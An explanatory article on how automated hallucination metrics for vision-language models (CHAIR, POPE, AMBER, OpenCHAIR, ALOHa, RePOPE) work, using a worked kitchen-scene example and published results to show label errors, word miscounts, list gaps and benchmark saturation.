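# Validity of automated hallucination metrics for multimodal models

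## What a hallucination score is supposed to measure

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about one. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a model described a woman with a phone as sitting on a bench, though the photograph contained no bench. This kind of error is called a hallucination. Checking captions by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automated metrics that estimate how often a model hallucinates.

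Researchers use hallucination scores to rank models and as evidence that a new training or text-generation method reduces hallucination. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, for example, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on human feedback and reported a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, a test they created. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask what a claim like "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures and whether the gain would carry over to another setting. The answer depends on what the evaluator counted as an error, which differs between evaluators.

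### A kitchen scene

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. An image shows a woman to the left of a table that holds a bowl and two cups, with a cat underneath. A model describes it as follows:

> A woman stands to the right of a table with a bowl, two cups and a knife. There may be a dog underneath.

The image contains the woman, the table, the bowl and both cups, but not the knife. The model put the woman on the wrong side of the table and left out the cat. It is also wrong about the dog, but it marked that statement as uncertain (a hedge) by writing "there may be".

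### Errors against the image and errors about the world

*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination as generated content that is inconsistent with the visual input. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. It sorts such claims into errors about objects, attributes (such as colour or size), relations and events. For example, mentioning a knife that is not in the image is an object error, and misstating where a woman is standing relative to a table is a relation error.

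An image can fail to support a statement without contradicting it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with a picture of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror on top of the chest contradicts the picture, because the top is visible and has no mirror on it. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers might be true, but nobody can tell from the picture. Yang and colleagues' definition counts both captions as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown and count only the false ones, so they would not count the letters. A model that often guesses at hidden contents will therefore look worse under Yang and colleagues' definition. That wider definition suits image description better, since a reader who cannot see the picture cannot tell a guess from an observation,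 so hallucination here means a statement that the image contradicts or does not support.

That leaves out errors about the world. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with real-world facts "factuality", and a text can have either without the other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in which a model describes an image correctly and then adds something false about the world. If the kitchen model had reported the cat and added that cats are reptiles, checking the photograph would not have exposed the mistake.

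In practice, researchers use "hallucination" more loosely than this. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines the broad and narrow senses in one taxonomy. Sun and colleagues told the workers comparing their model's answers that hallucinations are inaccuracies unsupported by "the image content or real-world knowledge". Two published hallucination scores can therefore count different mistakes.

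### Failure to recognise something

A model may also fail to recognise what an image shows. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from a lack of factual knowledge in four openly available models from 2024 and 2025. They asked about facts such as the native range of a pictured insect. To test recognition, they asked the model whether the image showed the correct species, then asked the same about three wrong ones. The model passed only if it answered "yes" for the correct species and "no" for the other three. If it passed but had answered the original question incorrectly, they repeated that question with the species named. A correct answer then meant that the model could recall the fact from the name but had not retrieved it from the picture.

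Most errors on photographs of plants and animals were factual. On between 51% and 64% of the questions, depending on the model, the model recognised the species but answered wrongly even when told its name. On between 6% and 26%, it failed to recognise the species. Vo and colleagues made the question set deliberately hard by removing every question that any of the four models could answer from a blank image, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs in ordinary use.

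A recognition failure inside the model does not always produce a hallucination, which is a property of the text. If a model cannot identify the animal under the table, its description may omit the animal, mark it as unidentified, or name the wrong one. Only the last is a hallucination. In the kitchen description, the missing cat and the possible dog are probably the same animal, so one recognition failure appears as both an omission and a hedged error.

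A model can also hallucinate an object because the preceding words make it likely, rather than because it misread the image. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the wrong words in captions with the predictions of two auxiliary models, one that saw only the image and one that saw only the preceding words. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the text-only model predicted "fork", the same error the captioning model made. Among the captioning models of 2018, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this kind. The kitchen knife could have the same origin, because knives often appear in sentences about tables and bowls. A hallucination score doesn't distinguish between these causes, since it counts the knife as an error in both cases.

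### Omission

An omission is something in the image that the description leaves out. Rohrbach and colleagues treat it as a separate failure from hallucination because captions are summaries, which aren't expected to list every object. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) likewise lists faithfulness to the image and the balance between detail and conciseness as distinct qualities of a caption. Readers weigh these qualities differently. In a study that Rohrbach and colleagues cite, some visually impaired people cared more about correctness and others cared more about coverage, the share of the image's content that a description mentions.

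Other researchers call omission a form of hallucination. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) use "omission hallucination" for missing an object that is present and "fabrication hallucination" for reporting one that is absent. Their results are a good reason to keep the two separate. They tested Visual Contrastive Decoding, a method that contrasts a model's output on the original image with its output on a distorted copy, and found that it reduced omissions but increased fabrications in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. A score that added the two together could have shown no change or even an improvement.

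### Three procedures

Object-list matching compares a caption with a list of the objects in the image. The list often comes from COCO, a public image dataset with labels for 80 object categories. A program finds the objects named in the caption, maps synonyms onto the categories and checks whether each one is on the list. CHAIR, the standard score of this type, measures both the share of named objects that are absent from the image and the share of captions with at least one such object.

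**Yes/no probing.** The evaluator gives the model an image and short questions with known answers, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of asking for a description. A program then compares the model's answers with the key. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, the most used test of this type. Its questions cover equal numbers of present and absent objects, and the paper reports accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the percentage of "yes" answers.

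A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers, which allows those answers to be in the model's own words. The evaluator gives the judge the question, the answer and something to check it against, which may be a reference answer, a written description of the image or the image itself. The result is a grade for each answer or the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench this way, with 96 open-ended questions. In a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, the judge decides whether the main answer matches the reference and then counts any further claims that contradict the image. By that count, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, hallucinated in 37% of its answers.

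### Precision, recall and the yes-rate

The terms in which researchers report these results are easiest to define on a small set of yes/no questions. Take ten questions, five about objects that are present and five about objects that are absent. Suppose that the model answers as follows:

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 4 | 2 |
| Model answers "no" | 1 | 3 |

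A false positive is a "yes" about an absent object, and this model has two. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms, 4 of 5, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This model's F1 score is 73%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 70%. It answers "yes" to 6 of the 10 questions, a yes-rate of 60%, but "yes" is the correct answer to only 50% of them.

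The yes-rate is needed because F1 can overstate how well a model performs. A model that ignores the pictures and answers "yes" to all ten questions has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, which is six points below the model in the table.

For captions, precision is the share of named objects that are in the image, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the caption names. A hallucinated object lowers precision and an omitted one lowers recall, so a metric based only on precision does not measure omissions.

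The same words mean something different when the task is to detect hallucinations in finished text. "Positive" then usually means "hallucinated", so a false positive is a correct statement that the detector wrongly flags. Yang and colleagues report that their OmniHallu detector has a precision of 85% and a recall of 81% on hallucinated claims in image descriptions. This means that 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations and that it caught 81% of the hallucinations present, so neither figure is a hallucination rate.

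### Reliability and validity

A metric can be a poor measuring instrument. Yan and colleagues evaluated six hallucination benchmarks using two concepts from psychological testing. Reliability is whether a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it, and validity is whether it measures what its makers say it measures. The evaluation used 20 versions of nine open models, mostly from 2023.

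One study measured reliability under repetition by running each benchmark twice with different random seeds and computing the correlation between the two sets of model scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. POPE reached 0.9996. GAVIE, a benchmark in which a judge model grades the answers, reached 0.91. Even with that correlation, a model that came second in one GAVIE run was missing from the top five in the other.

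Rewording affected POPE far more. When Yan and colleagues made its questions negative, which flipped each correct answer, the correlation with the original scores dropped to 0.36. They attribute this to models that tend to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Some of the drop may also reflect trouble with negation, since a negative question tests grammar as well as vision.

To assess validity, the study first checked by hand whether the questions in a sample of items were clear and the reference answers true. In POPE, 84% of the items passed, and the failures came mainly from errors in the COCO labels. The study then had people judge the models' responses and correlated those judgements with the automatic scores, treating the human judgements as the trusted criterion. The correlation was 0.96 for POPE and 0.75 for MMHal-Bench.

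The 0.96 correlation supports POPE's automatic marking of responses, because the people judged responses to POPE's own questions. It does not establish that a model with a good POPE score writes accurate descriptions, and Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results sometimes disagree with what the same model writes in a detailed description. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the rates themselves are accurate. A metric that reported exactly half the true hallucination rate for every model would correlate perfectly with human judgement and rank the models correctly, even though every rate it reported was wrong.

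## Matching captions against a list of objects

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, compares a caption with the objects in the image. Before CHAIR, researchers mostly compared a caption's wording with captions that people had written for the same image, which can give a caption with a hallucination a higher score than a correct one. In the example of the woman with a phone, the caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a widely used measure of overlap in wording, while a correct caption without the bench scored only 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues also found that training a captioning model to maximise CIDEr could increase hallucination. After such training, one model's CIDEr score rose by 9%, but the share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

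### How CHAIR works

A program does the comparison in five steps, without a language model:

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks up each word in a fixed list of synonyms and maps it onto one of COCO's 80 object categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It ignores words that are not on the list.
3. It treats certain two-word names as a unit, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
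4. It builds a reference set for the image. The set combines the categories that COCO's annotators outlined in the image with the categories it finds, by the same word matching, in human-written captions.
5. It marks an object in the caption as hallucinated if its category is missing from the reference set.

The synonym list prevents false alarms. Without it, a program would flag "dog" as a hallucination wherever the human captions used "puppy" (*Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, 2022).

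The two scores are:

CHAIR-i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Captioning models in 2018 usually wrote single-sentence captions. Current models write paragraphs, and researchers now usually compute CHAIR-s per caption instead of per sentence.

In the kitchen description, the program finds six objects: person, dining table, bowl, cup, knife and dog. The knife and the dog are not in the image, so CHAIR-i is 2/6, or 33%, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. The calculation does not account for the fact that the caption puts the woman on the wrong side of the table, omits the cat and hedges its statement about the dog. It also does not account for the number of cups, since "two cups" and "five cups" both become "cup".

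Rohrbach and colleagues needed both COCO's object outlines and its captions because each source misses some objects. COCO's annotators did not outline coffee tables or side tables under the category "dining table", but people writing captions call all of these "table". Captions leave out many objects that the annotators outlined. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, they measured higher hallucination rates, which they judged to be wrong.

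The method has changed little since. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses the official vocabulary, the same union of labels and captions, and 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set. The prompt is "Please describe this image in detail."

### Counting the same captions in different ways

A caption may name the same object several times, and it matters whether each mention counts. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) ran several models on 500 COCO images and published counts with and without repeated mentions. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) with Qwen3-VL-8B (2025). The first column is calculated from Wang and Lai's counts of present and absent objects.

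| | Absent objects, each counted once per image | Official CHAIR-i | Official CHAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27% | 9.5% | 57.8% |

Qwen3-VL-8B looks better than LLaVA-1.5-7B on CHAIR-i and worse on CHAIR-s, but the two models are about equal when each object counts once. Qwen3-VL-8B's CHAIR-i is probably low because the official script counts every mention of an object. Its descriptions average 318 words, against 92 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and long descriptions repeatedly mention objects that are really there. Longer descriptions also have more chances to contain at least one error, which raises CHAIR-s.

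Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Wang and Lai quote another 2026 paper in which the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B has a CHAIR-s of 24.8%, less than half their own figure. The images differed, and other details of the set-up may have too. They therefore compare methods only by how much each one lowers its own baseline's score, which is a sensible rule for any reader of CHAIR results.

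### Words that do not name objects

CHAIR's script matches words regardless of their meaning in the sentence. If a model describes "an orange cat", the script records the fruit and flags it as a hallucination unless the image contains one. It reduces "seated" to "seat", which it counts as a chair, and "tied" to "tie", which it counts as the item of clothing. It also counts a dog as mentioned when the caption says "no dog".

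Wang and Lai wrote rules to remove these miscounts and applied them to captions from four models and to captions from Qwen3-VL-8B with their own mitigation method switched on. Whenever the model names a new object, that method queries the same model separately about whether the object is in the image. It combines the answer with signals from the model's internal states, and in the setting shown here it rejects about the riskiest 35% of mentions.

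| Model | Official hallucinations | Miscounts | "Orange" as a colour | Forms such as "seated" and "tied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 431 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 214 | 51 | 26 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 440 | 127 | 80 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 491 | 140 | 83 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with mitigation | 137 | 123 | 70 | 50 |

The miscounts hardly matter for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they make up between 24% and 29% of all official hallucinations for the three Qwen models. These models write longer captions and use colour words and "seated" more often. The script was written when captions were short and resembled COCO's human captions, so more errors on newer models' prose are to be expected.

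Miscounts can reverse a ranking. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in fewer captions than Qwen3-VL-8B according to the official CHAIR-s (50.0% against 57.8%), but in more captions once the miscounts are removed (49.4% against 46.0%).

Miscounts matter most when scores are low. With mitigation, Qwen3-VL-8B still had 137 official hallucinations, of which 123, or 90%, were miscounts. Its official CHAIR-s was 24.4%, but only 2.6% of captions contained a hallucination that remained after applying the rules. The script flagged the other 21.8% only because of words like "orange" and "seated". A model that wrote in this style and never invented an object would therefore still have a CHAIR-s of more than 20%. If two methods applied to such a model score 24% and 21%, the difference may only reflect how often each one leads the model to use words like "orange". Miscounts also make improvements look smaller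 than they are. The official CHAIR-s fell by 58%, while the corrected one fell by 94%.

The correction makes Wang and Lai's own method look better, so it deserves some scrutiny. They derived the rules from the captions of unmodified models on a separate set of images. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, read the 232 distinct items that the rules had removed from the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It found that 221 did not refer to the object they had been matched to and that 7 were negations. The other 4 came from captions of a single image and contained the phrase "orange fruit", which may or may not refer to an orange. The result looks solid, and anyone can repeat the check without seeing the images because it concerns only the meaning of the words.

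Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, describe errors by CHAIR that no rule about single words would catch. If a caption calls an empty park "a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon", CHAIR flags the people as hallucinated. It also flags a cat if the caption quotes the word "cat" from a shirt. To find such cases, Chen and colleagues gave a language model each caption with the list of objects CHAIR had found in it, and asked which words really referred to objects in the image. This filter removed 10% to 15% of the objects for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. That is a share of all the objects found, including the correct ones, so it can't be compared directly with Wang and Lai's percentages.

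Some conclusions held despite the noise. Chen and colleagues used CHAIR's labels to compare methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's internal signals, and the methods' relative performance was similar with and without the filter. The methods were all tested on the same captions, and therefore on the same false labels. When a study compares models that write differently, false labels can affect their scores unequally.

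### Gaps in the labels

An object may also be in the image but missing from the reference set. Wang and Lai checked how often this happened among the 313 hallucinations of Qwen3-VL-8B that remained after they removed the miscounts. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at each image twice, without being given the labels or told which version of the model had written the caption.

It classified the object as absent in both passes in only 58 of the 313 cases. In 114 cases it classified the word as meaning something else, as in "vessel sink", where the script had counted "vessel" as a boat. In 33 cases the object was in the image but missing from the labels. In another 41 the object was a borderline member of the category, as a stool might be for "chair". The two passes gave conflicting or unclear results for the remaining 67.

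The check confirmed 58 of the original 440 hallucinations (13%). These occurred in 54 of the 500 images (11%), whereas the official CHAIR-s was 57.8%. With mitigation, the check confirmed none of the 137 official hallucinations.

These figures are less certain than the number of miscounts. Both passes used the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice, and the passes gave the same verdict only 82% of the time. The count of confirmed errors is also conservative because it requires two verdicts of "absent". Accepting one verdict raises it from 58 to 99, still less than a quarter of 440. Other results support the check. Claude Opus 5.5 did not reject any of 35 correctly labelled objects twice, and a second Claude model agreed with its division into "absent" and "other" on 54 of 60 sampled items. Wang and Lai did not run this check on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose captions contain few miscounts,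 so there is no basis here for applying the 13% to older models.

CHAIR can also miss errors about objects on its list. If an image shows one person on the left and the caption adds a second person on the right, the script finds "person" in the reference set and counts both mentions as correct. Chen and colleagues point out that CHAIR cannot tell one instance of a category from another. The hallucination rate it reports may therefore be too high or too low, depending on the model and the images.

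### A fuller list and four scores

One remedy is to label images more thoroughly. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels 1,004 images for 337 kinds of object, more than four times COCO's 80, and includes background objects that COCO leaves out, such as floors and carpets. The images came from a photo-sharing site and from the part of COCO whose labels are not public. This was meant to avoid images with published labels. Developers often train on those, so a model may do unusually well on them.

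The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its answer and discards every noun that is not on the benchmark's overall list, such as "picture" or "distance". Call the remaining objects R. Call the objects annotated in this image A, and call H a set of absent objects that the annotators thought a model was likely to imagine. AMBER then computes four scores for the description:

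CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

Here |R| is the number of objects in R, and R ∩ A is the set of objects in both R and A. Cover measures coverage, Hal flags any description that contains a hallucinated object, and Cog measures how many of the named objects are errors that the annotators had predicted.

Suppose the annotators of the kitchen image had listed the woman, the table, the bowl, the cups and the cat, and had predicted that a model might hallucinate a knife. The description names four of the five listed objects, plus the knife and the dog. CHAIR is 2/6 (33%), Cover is 4/5 (80%), Hal is 1, and Cog is 1/6 (17%). Omitting the cat lowers Cover, whereas it had no effect on the original CHAIR.

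The benchmark reports the average of each score over all descriptions. Wang and Lai obtained these results for the same two models as before:

| | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 7.7% | 51.7% | 36.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 7.6% | 74.5% | 60.1% | 3.5% |

The two models score the same on CHAIR. The newer one mentions far more of what is in the images (Cover), but its descriptions are about three times as long and contain an error far more often (Hal). Either model can therefore look better, depending on whether a report gives only Cover or only Hal.

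*Language Bias in LVLMs* (Chen and Li, 2026) still uses AMBER, and lists its four scores for several training methods meant to reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. OPA-DPO lowers CHAIR from the untrained baseline's 8.5% to 2.2%, but it also lowers Cover from 50.5% to 47.9%. mDPO lowers CHAIR only to 4.4%, but its Cover is slightly higher than the baseline's. OPA-DPO, unlike mDPO, therefore seems to have given up a little coverage for its lower error rate.

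In the same comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 8.5% on AMBER's version of CHAIR and 25.2% on the CHAIR-i of Object HalBench, another benchmark. Wang and Lai ran the original script on COCO and got a CHAIR-i of 14.0% for the same model. The versions use different images, object lists and counting rules, so a percentage labelled "CHAIR" means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

AMBER has some of the same faults as word matching. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their program may count the colour orange as a fruit, or the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. They also chose images with clear content and dropped those that were too hard to annotate. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but models with a low error rate on such images may make more errors on cluttered scenes. The most serious limitation is that AMBER discards nouns missing from its list, so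 if a model adds a corkscrew to the kitchen and "corkscrew" is not listed, none of the four scores changes.

### Hallucinations outside the list

To measure how much this step misses, Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 check every noun in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of 500 AMBER images against the images, again in two separate passes. They counted a noun as a hallucination only if both passes found the object absent. They compared the unmodified model with two versions of their mitigation method, one that checked only objects on AMBER's list and one that used a much larger vocabulary of 21,451 nouns.

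| | Hallucinations on AMBER's list | Hallucinations outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 159 | 153 | 312 |
| Checking listed objects only | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Checking the larger vocabulary | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Almost half of the unmodified model's hallucinations were outside the list, even though the list is four times as long as COCO's. When the method checked only listed objects, hallucinations on the list disappeared and those outside it rose from 153 to 210. The 95% interval for the increase is wide, from 29 to 85, but excludes zero. A score based on the list would have shown that the method removed every hallucination, although the total had fallen by only a third.

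The increase comes from how the method handles a rejected object. It bans the words for that object and lets the model continue from an earlier point. The image and the preceding text are still the same, so the model often produces a similar object under another name. Wang and Lai had to block misspellings such as "banannas", split words such as "hand bag", and switches to another language. Before they blocked these switches, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a rejected object in Chinese in 83 of its captions for AMBER's 1,004 images.

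In a smaller test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, counting only hallucinations of listed objects favored the worse of two settings. The test used 100 images and a single judging pass, so the numbers are only suggestive. Checking listed objects and rejecting 30% of mentions reduced total hallucinations from 75 to 29. Rejecting 40% raised the total to 36, even though hallucinations of listed objects fell from 4 to 3.

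Methods that do not ban particular words may not shift errors in this way, but Wang and Lai did not test any. The risk is still plausible for any method tuned on a list-based score, because such a score does not penalize hallucinations of unlisted objects. The larger vocabulary solved most of the problem in this experiment, but the model also named 24% fewer objects that were really in the images.

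### Scoring without a fixed list

*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish and Yanuka, 2023) introduces OpenCHAIR, a benchmark that removes the fixed vocabulary. A language model writes varied captions, and an image generator produces a picture from each one (*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, 2025). The benchmark therefore includes rare objects that COCO's categories do not cover, without requiring anyone to label photographs.

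The scoring also differs. The program extracts the concrete objects from the tested model's caption and then, according to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), uses a language model to identify which of them are hallucinated. This requires no synonym list, because the language model can accept "dog" as correct when the original caption mentions a "spaniel".

However, OpenCHAIR's reference is the text from which the picture was generated, and the image generator may leave out a requested object or add an unrequested one. If the text asks for a kitchen with a samovar and the picture also contains a spoon, a model that correctly reports the spoon may be penalized. If the samovar is missing, a model that names it anyway may receive credit. OpenCHAIR removes the limit on vocabulary but introduces errors from the image generator and from the judging language model. Models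 may also perform differently on synthetic pictures than on photographs.

ALOHa keeps real images but changes how caption objects are matched to the reference list. A language model first extracts the caption's objects that could be visible in an image. The reference objects come from human captions and from an object detector, a program that locates and names objects in a picture. ALOHa then measures how similar each caption object is in meaning to each reference object. Finally, it pairs them so that no object is used twice and the total similarity is as high as possible, which is called Hungarian matching. A caption object with no close match is likely a hallucination.

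In the kitchen example, the woman, table, bowl and cup in the caption would each match the same object in the reference list. That leaves the knife and the dog in the caption and the cat in the reference list. "Dog" is closer in meaning to "cat" than "knife" is, so the dog would be paired with the cat and the knife would be left unmatched. The dog would then look less like a hallucination than the knife, although both are absent. In some ways this is reasonable, since mistaking a cat for a dog is a smaller error than inventing a knife. But to count how many named objects are absent, a user has to choose a similarity cut-off, and the count depends on that choice.

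*ALOHa* (2024) reports that its metric correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on HAT, a set of COCO captions that people had annotated for hallucinations, and 30.8% more on nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside COCO's categories. The larger gain on nocaps is consistent with the fixed vocabulary being the main obstacle. These percentages do not measure how many correct objects a metric wrongly flags, which was CHAIR's larger problem with Qwen3-VL-8B.

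Both repairs still depend on a reference text or a set of reference objects, and long descriptions mention many things that no reference contains. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the caption against the image itself. It uses visual grounding, in which a separate model tries to locate a named object in the picture, and needs no human annotations. The paper reports better agreement with human judgements than earlier measures achieve. This approach avoids the problem of missing labels, but the score now depends on how well the grounding model locates objects. If that model misses a small cup at the edge of the table, a correct mention of the cup is counted as a hallucination.

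## Building and reading yes/no questions

In yes/no probing, the scoring program only has to recognise two possible answers, rather than find and match the nouns in a caption. Another reason Li and colleagues designed POPE in 2023 was that CHAIR scores changed too much with the instruction. They had five vision-language models of that year caption COCO images, once with "Generate a short caption of the image" and once with "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second instruction, LLaVA's captions grew from an average of 64 words to 91, and its CHAIR-i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. MultiModal-GPT's CHAIR-i rose from 11.1% to 18.2%, so the two models' ranking reversed.

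CHAIR also favoured short captions. InstructBLIP had the lowest CHAIR-i, about 2.5% with either instruction, but its captions averaged only about eight words. With POPE, the evaluator chooses the objects and every model answers the same questions about them.

### How POPE is built

Li and colleagues took 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three annotated objects, and wrote six questions per image. Three are about objects that COCO's annotators marked in the image, and three are about objects they did not mark. The questions cover only whether an object is there, not its colour, number or position. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects, and each produces its own set of 3,000 questions, called a split:

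- **Random:** any three COCO categories that are not in the image.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent categories in the dataset that are not in the image.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For the kitchen image, the random split might include a question about a zebra, the popular split about a car, and the adversarial split about a knife. The popular and adversarial splits are based on which objects the models tended to hallucinate in their captions. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most frequent categories. In images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten categories that most often appear with one.

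The splits differ in difficulty. InstructBLIP's F1 was 89% on the random split, 83% on the popular one and 78% on the adversarial one. All three use the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so the decline comes almost entirely from the questions about absent objects, and an average over the splits counts the shared questions three times.

To test whether POPE is more stable than CHAIR, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the POPE questions in four wordings. The F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 points for CHAIR-i across four caption instructions. This is weak evidence that POPE is more stable, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in the standard wording. Its four F1 scores were all between 66.7% and 68.7%, close to the 66.7% that a model would get in any wording by always answering "yes".

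Comparing the answers with the models' own captions is more convincing. MiniGPT-4 mentioned 1,034 objects in its captions and confirmed 961 of them when asked. It answered "no" about 1,445 objects, and only five of those appeared in its captions. Captions leave out many objects, so the second result is easier to achieve than the first.

### Errors in the answer key

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) measured how often errors in COCO's annotations make POPE's answer key wrong. Two people relabelled the questions for all 500 images, agreeing on whether the object in each question was visible, not visible or ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions.

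Most of the problems were in questions whose official answer is "yes". Of those questions, 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The ambiguous cases include a teddy bear marked as a bear, which is right or wrong depending on how one defines "bear".

Of the questions whose official answer is "no", only 1.7% had the wrong label and 4.3% were ambiguous. In these cases, the annotators had usually missed something small or hidden, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Both problems were rarest on the random split, where 0.3% of the "no" labels were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous, compared with 2.2% and 7.3% on the adversarial split. The adversarial rates are higher because that split asks about objects that often accompany the others in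 an image, which are more likely to be there unnoticed.

In an earlier relabelling, *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) corrected POPE's labels and removed ambiguous questions to create POPE-R. On the random split, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 84.5% to 89.5%, with higher recall and slightly lower precision. Their published scores imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about 42% of the remaining questions, down from 50%. The share in RePOPE's random split is also 42%.

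### Changes in rank

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 openly available models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, with both sets of labels. The table shows five of them. All figures are averages over the three splits.

| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | Present objects denied | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 98 → 12 | 217 → 215 |
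| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 206 → 56 | 86 → 84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) | 132 → 47 | 197 → 213 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 254 → 78 | 64 → 60 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 305 → 117 | 40 → 44 |

The faulty "yes" labels had penalised models that answered "yes" less often. InternVL2.5-78B correctly denied that parsley was broccoli, for example, but the original key counted its answer as a missed object. At least 176 of its 254 apparent misses were on questions that Neuhaus and Hein corrected or dropped. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" more often and had lost fewer points this way, so the correction raised its F1 by less than it raised most other models' scores.

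The original ranking was already fragile, since only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth. With the corrected labels, the top three models are within about 0.1 points of each other, so their order also means little.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when most models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. This is clearest on the random split, where, under the original labels, Ovis2-4B wrongly confirmed only 24 of 1,500 absent objects and PaliGemma2-3B only 10.

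After relabelling, the number of false positives on this split nearly doubled for most models. Ovis2-4B went from 24 to 49 and InternVL2.5-26B from 60 to 111. The models' answers were the same, but the key had changed from "yes" to "no" on about 140 questions. Many of these concern look-alikes, so a model that mistook a scooter for a motorcycle was marked correct under the old key and now had a false positive. At least 25 of Ovis2-4B's 49 false positives come from the relabelled questions. Errors on the objects originally labelled absent had become so rare that mistakes in the key outweighed them.

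On the adversarial split, the labels for the same questions flipped, but total false positives fell slightly. InternVL2.5-26B's count dropped from 361 to 317. Many objects it had supposedly hallucinated were either in the image or ambiguous.

*SpecLook* (2026) provides a more recent measurement, using a system that chooses which parts of an image to examine. After a single view, the system gave 234 answers that POPE's original key marked as wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of these were correct and 41 were ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors (24%). The system sends other questions on for a further check, and those may contain a larger share of real errors. In the paper's main comparison, the corrected labels increased the system's lead over a rival method on the adversarial split from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the model each was combined with.

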